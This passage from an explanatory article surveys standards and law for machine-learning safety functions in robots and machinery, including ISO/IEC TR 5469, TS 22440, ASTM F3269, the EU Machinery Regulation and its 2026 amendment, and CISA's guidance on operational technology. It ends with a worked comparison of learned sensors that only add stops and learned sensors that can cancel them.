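| A2 | Works within the safety system without making such decisions | A network tells a technician that the scanner is getting dirty |
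| B1 and B2 | Helps to develop the safety function, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions | A language model drafts the stopping rule |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network drives the robot, and its mistakes make the supervisor act more often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and separate enough not to affect it | A network in the office forecasts next week's orders |

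It also sorts the technology into three classes according to how far developers can verify it. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify the properties it needs and find methods that reduce risk enough. For Class III, no such set of properties and methods is known.

The two scales apply together. A small model with a few inputs and a known physical basis might be in Class I and suitable even for level A1. A large vision model is more likely to be in Class II or III. If it is in Class III, there is no accepted way to use it in a safety function, but it can still control the robot if the supervisor provides the protection. For Class II, TR 5469 proposes criteria for each of three stages: collecting the data, building the model and producing its outputs.

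The Bureau of Indian Standards' text also explains why more training may not help. Adding common examples can steer a model away from rare but real situations, and a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour its developers tested.

A successor, TS 22440, would replace this information with requirements. Its first part will contain the requirements, the second guidance and the third examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an entry by the German standards body DIN, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a development tool, and conventional safety functions that protect people from a system that uses AI. The last of these is the supervisor design. TS 22440 will be used alongside existing safety standards, so a developer would still have to meet IEC 61508 or ISO 13849-1.

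The specification was due in 2026 but has moved slowly. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and several more stages normally follow. DIN lists the first part as a project, not a finished standard.

### Industrial and balancing robots

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, generally required PL d with two channels for a robot's safety functions. A major revision in 2025 set requirements for individual functions and added rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which were previously in a separate document. A robot arm's speed limit needs the same reliability whether a neural network or a written program moves the arm. A manufacturer can therefore add a learned controller without changing the safety functions, as long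 as those functions remain separate from the controller and the new movements stay within their limits.

This separation is much harder to achieve in robots that must balance. An ISO working group is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which includes two-legged robots and some wheeled ones. A walking robot that loses power falls, so its safe stop depends on the program that keeps it upright. If that program is a neural network, it takes part in the safety function and moves from usage level C to A1. The developers must then either verify the network or supply a separate, simpler controller that can lower the robot safely from any position it is likely to reach.

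### Bounding an unproven function in aviation

Aviation has a standard for the supervisor itself, ASTM F3269, which applies the Simplex architecture to functions that are too complex to verify. Developers must verify the monitor, switch and recovery function to the level the hazard requires, but they can use a less stringent process for the complex function.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI separates models that are fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covered only models that finish learning before flight. Engineers can at least test a fixed model in the form it will have in service.

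Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, review these documents along with nuclear and space guidance. They find that the aviation and space sources describe placing a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, restricting it with hard limits and keeping a person able to intervene. In their abstract, they write that guidance "now requires" this pattern, which is too strong. They acknowledge later that the sources include concept papers, a proposed rule and research articles, and do not form a single certification system.

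### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, is the most specific law on learned safety functions. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers warehouse robots and factory machines, but not cars, most aircraft or military equipment. Software counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function and its failure would endanger people.

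Annex I of the regulation lists products that need special assessment. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but only those systems need the special assessment. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess everything in Part A. The manufacturer cannot approve these products alone, even if it follows every relevant standard.

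Part B includes logic units for safety functions and conventional devices that detect people. Their manufacturers may do the assessment themselves if they fully apply official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

| Part of the robot | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner that detects people | Part B | Manufacturer, if it fully applies suitable standards |
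| Supervisor's logic unit | Part B | Manufacturer, under the same condition |
| Camera with a model that stops the robot and keeps learning | Part A | Outside body |
| Camera with a model that stops the robot and no longer changes | Unsettled | Outside body, or possibly the manufacturer |
| Neural network that only drives the robot | In neither part | Manufacturer, with the rest of the robot |

The fourth row is unsettled because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers a model that is fixed after training, because the model evolved during training and its behaviour shows the result. On this reading, most machine-learning safety components would need an outside assessment, which would bring business to companies like Intertek.

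A narrower reading has some support. Manufacturers must consider hazards that they can foresee at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour, and this wording suggests changes after the sale. However, Part A makes no explicit exception for fixed models, and a fixed network is as hard to inspect as one that is still learning.

The European Commission is writing a guide that could help, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the Commission's editorial group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions by October 2026. Until a court or the legislators settle the question, a manufacturer with a fixed model takes less legal risk by using an outside body.

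### Requirements for the controller

If a separate supervisor performs the safety function, the driving network falls outside Part A but is still subject to the regulation, because Annex III sets requirements for all control systems. A fault in the hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, and a failed wireless connection must not create a hazard.

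The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during learning. A supervisor that learned to shorten its stopping distance because the aisles were usually empty would break this rule.

Further requirements apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. They must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and it must always be possible to correct them. A supervisor can enforce the movement space with simple position limits, but enforcing the defined task is much harder because a robot can misuse an object without leaving its permitted area. If software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the manufacturer must keep these records for a year.

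### The amendment of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, the European Union removed most of the AI Act's direct obligations for machinery through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Without this change, a manufacturer of a machine with an AI safety component would have had to comply with the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

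The Commission must add health and safety rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and the reporting of serious incidents. Under the AI Act, the people in charge of a high-risk system should be able to halt it in a safe state, and backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness. If the new rules keep these points, they could give safety supervisors a clearer place in machinery law.

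The amendment does not change the list in Annex I, so outside assessment of learned safety components still begins in January 2027. For up to 18 months after that, assessors may have to work without the new AI rules. In the meantime, the amendment lets manufacturers use standards written for the AI Act, but this helps only once suitable standards exist.

For aviation, the amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules on AI safety components. The Council of the European Union's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would also amend the Machinery Regulation, but its changes concern digitalisation and common technical specifications. It was still under negotiation in March 2026.

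### Guidance for industrial control systems

Security agencies have taken a firmer position on plants and infrastructure. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the FBI, the National Security Agency and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not legally binding and is for organisations that run equipment such as dams, water treatment works and traffic systems.

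The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They recommend setting performance limits that trigger a return to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise against giving AI much active control without a person in the loop, but warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person approving commands could not replace an independent safety supervisor on a robot that moves 2 metres in a second.

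The strong wording does not cover every learned model. CISA and its partners list small, pre-trained models in local controllers as a possible use of AI, including to keep equipment in a known safe state. They also expect that some safety thresholds could move from fixed limits to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Learned detectors raise many false alarms and perform much worse in unfamiliar conditions, so a plant that adopts anomaly detection should keep the fixed limit as well.

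### The dispute over learned safety functions

Grosvenor and colleagues, who all work for the company that builds the system they describe, argue for excluding learned models from the final decision. In their design, learned models propose actions, a program with fixed rules can block them, and the final decision comes from a validated physical calculation. They argue that a model's confidence can't replace an independent check because it has all the same blind spots as the model. They conclude that large language models should not be used to automate important safety decisions.

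One test compared five methods of predicting dangerous encounters between objects in orbit. A learned model combined with validated orbit calculations scored highest, so giving the physics calculations priority did not reduce accuracy. The result is less relevant to a warehouse, because known equations describe an orbit very well, while no equation can determine whether a dark shape in an aisle is a crouching worker.

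A laser scanner can miss a hand below the plane it measures and can stop a machine for plastic wrap. A camera with a learned model could detect the hand and ignore the plastic, and Agility's Digit 5 takes this approach. Supporters of learned sensing can fairly argue that banning it would make people less safe wherever a learned sensor would prevent an injury that a scanner would not.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the learned sensor can only add protection. Suppose the scanner misses 1 person in 1,000 because they are outside its plane, and the learned sensor, a camera, detects nine out of ten of those people. If either device can stop the robot, together they miss only 1 person in 10,000. The scanner still has to meet PL d, but the camera does not need a level of its own because the safety calculation does not include it. Adding the camera does make the robot stop needlessly more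 often.

Learned sensing needs far stronger evidence if it can cancel a stop. Suppose the camera can override the scanner when it recognises a pallet, and it mistakes 1 person in 10,000 for one. If the robot meets ten people an hour, it fails to stop for a person once every 1,000 hours on average. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so the camera's failure rate would be 1,000 times too high. Yet this use would save the most working time, because it removes needless stops. NVIDIA's forklift example uses learned models this way when it mutes the onboard protection.

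Certification has not resolved the dispute. The approvals described earlier for NVIDIA, Mobileye and the Mercedes CLA concern hardware, engineering processes, safety management or compliance with vehicle rules. None assigns an integrity or performance level to a learned model's detection of people. A buyer should therefore check what a certificate covers, because "PL d" on a camera may refer only to its electronics. A certificate for the detection itself would also need to state which people, postures, lighting and distances it covers, and how often the model missed someone under those conditions.
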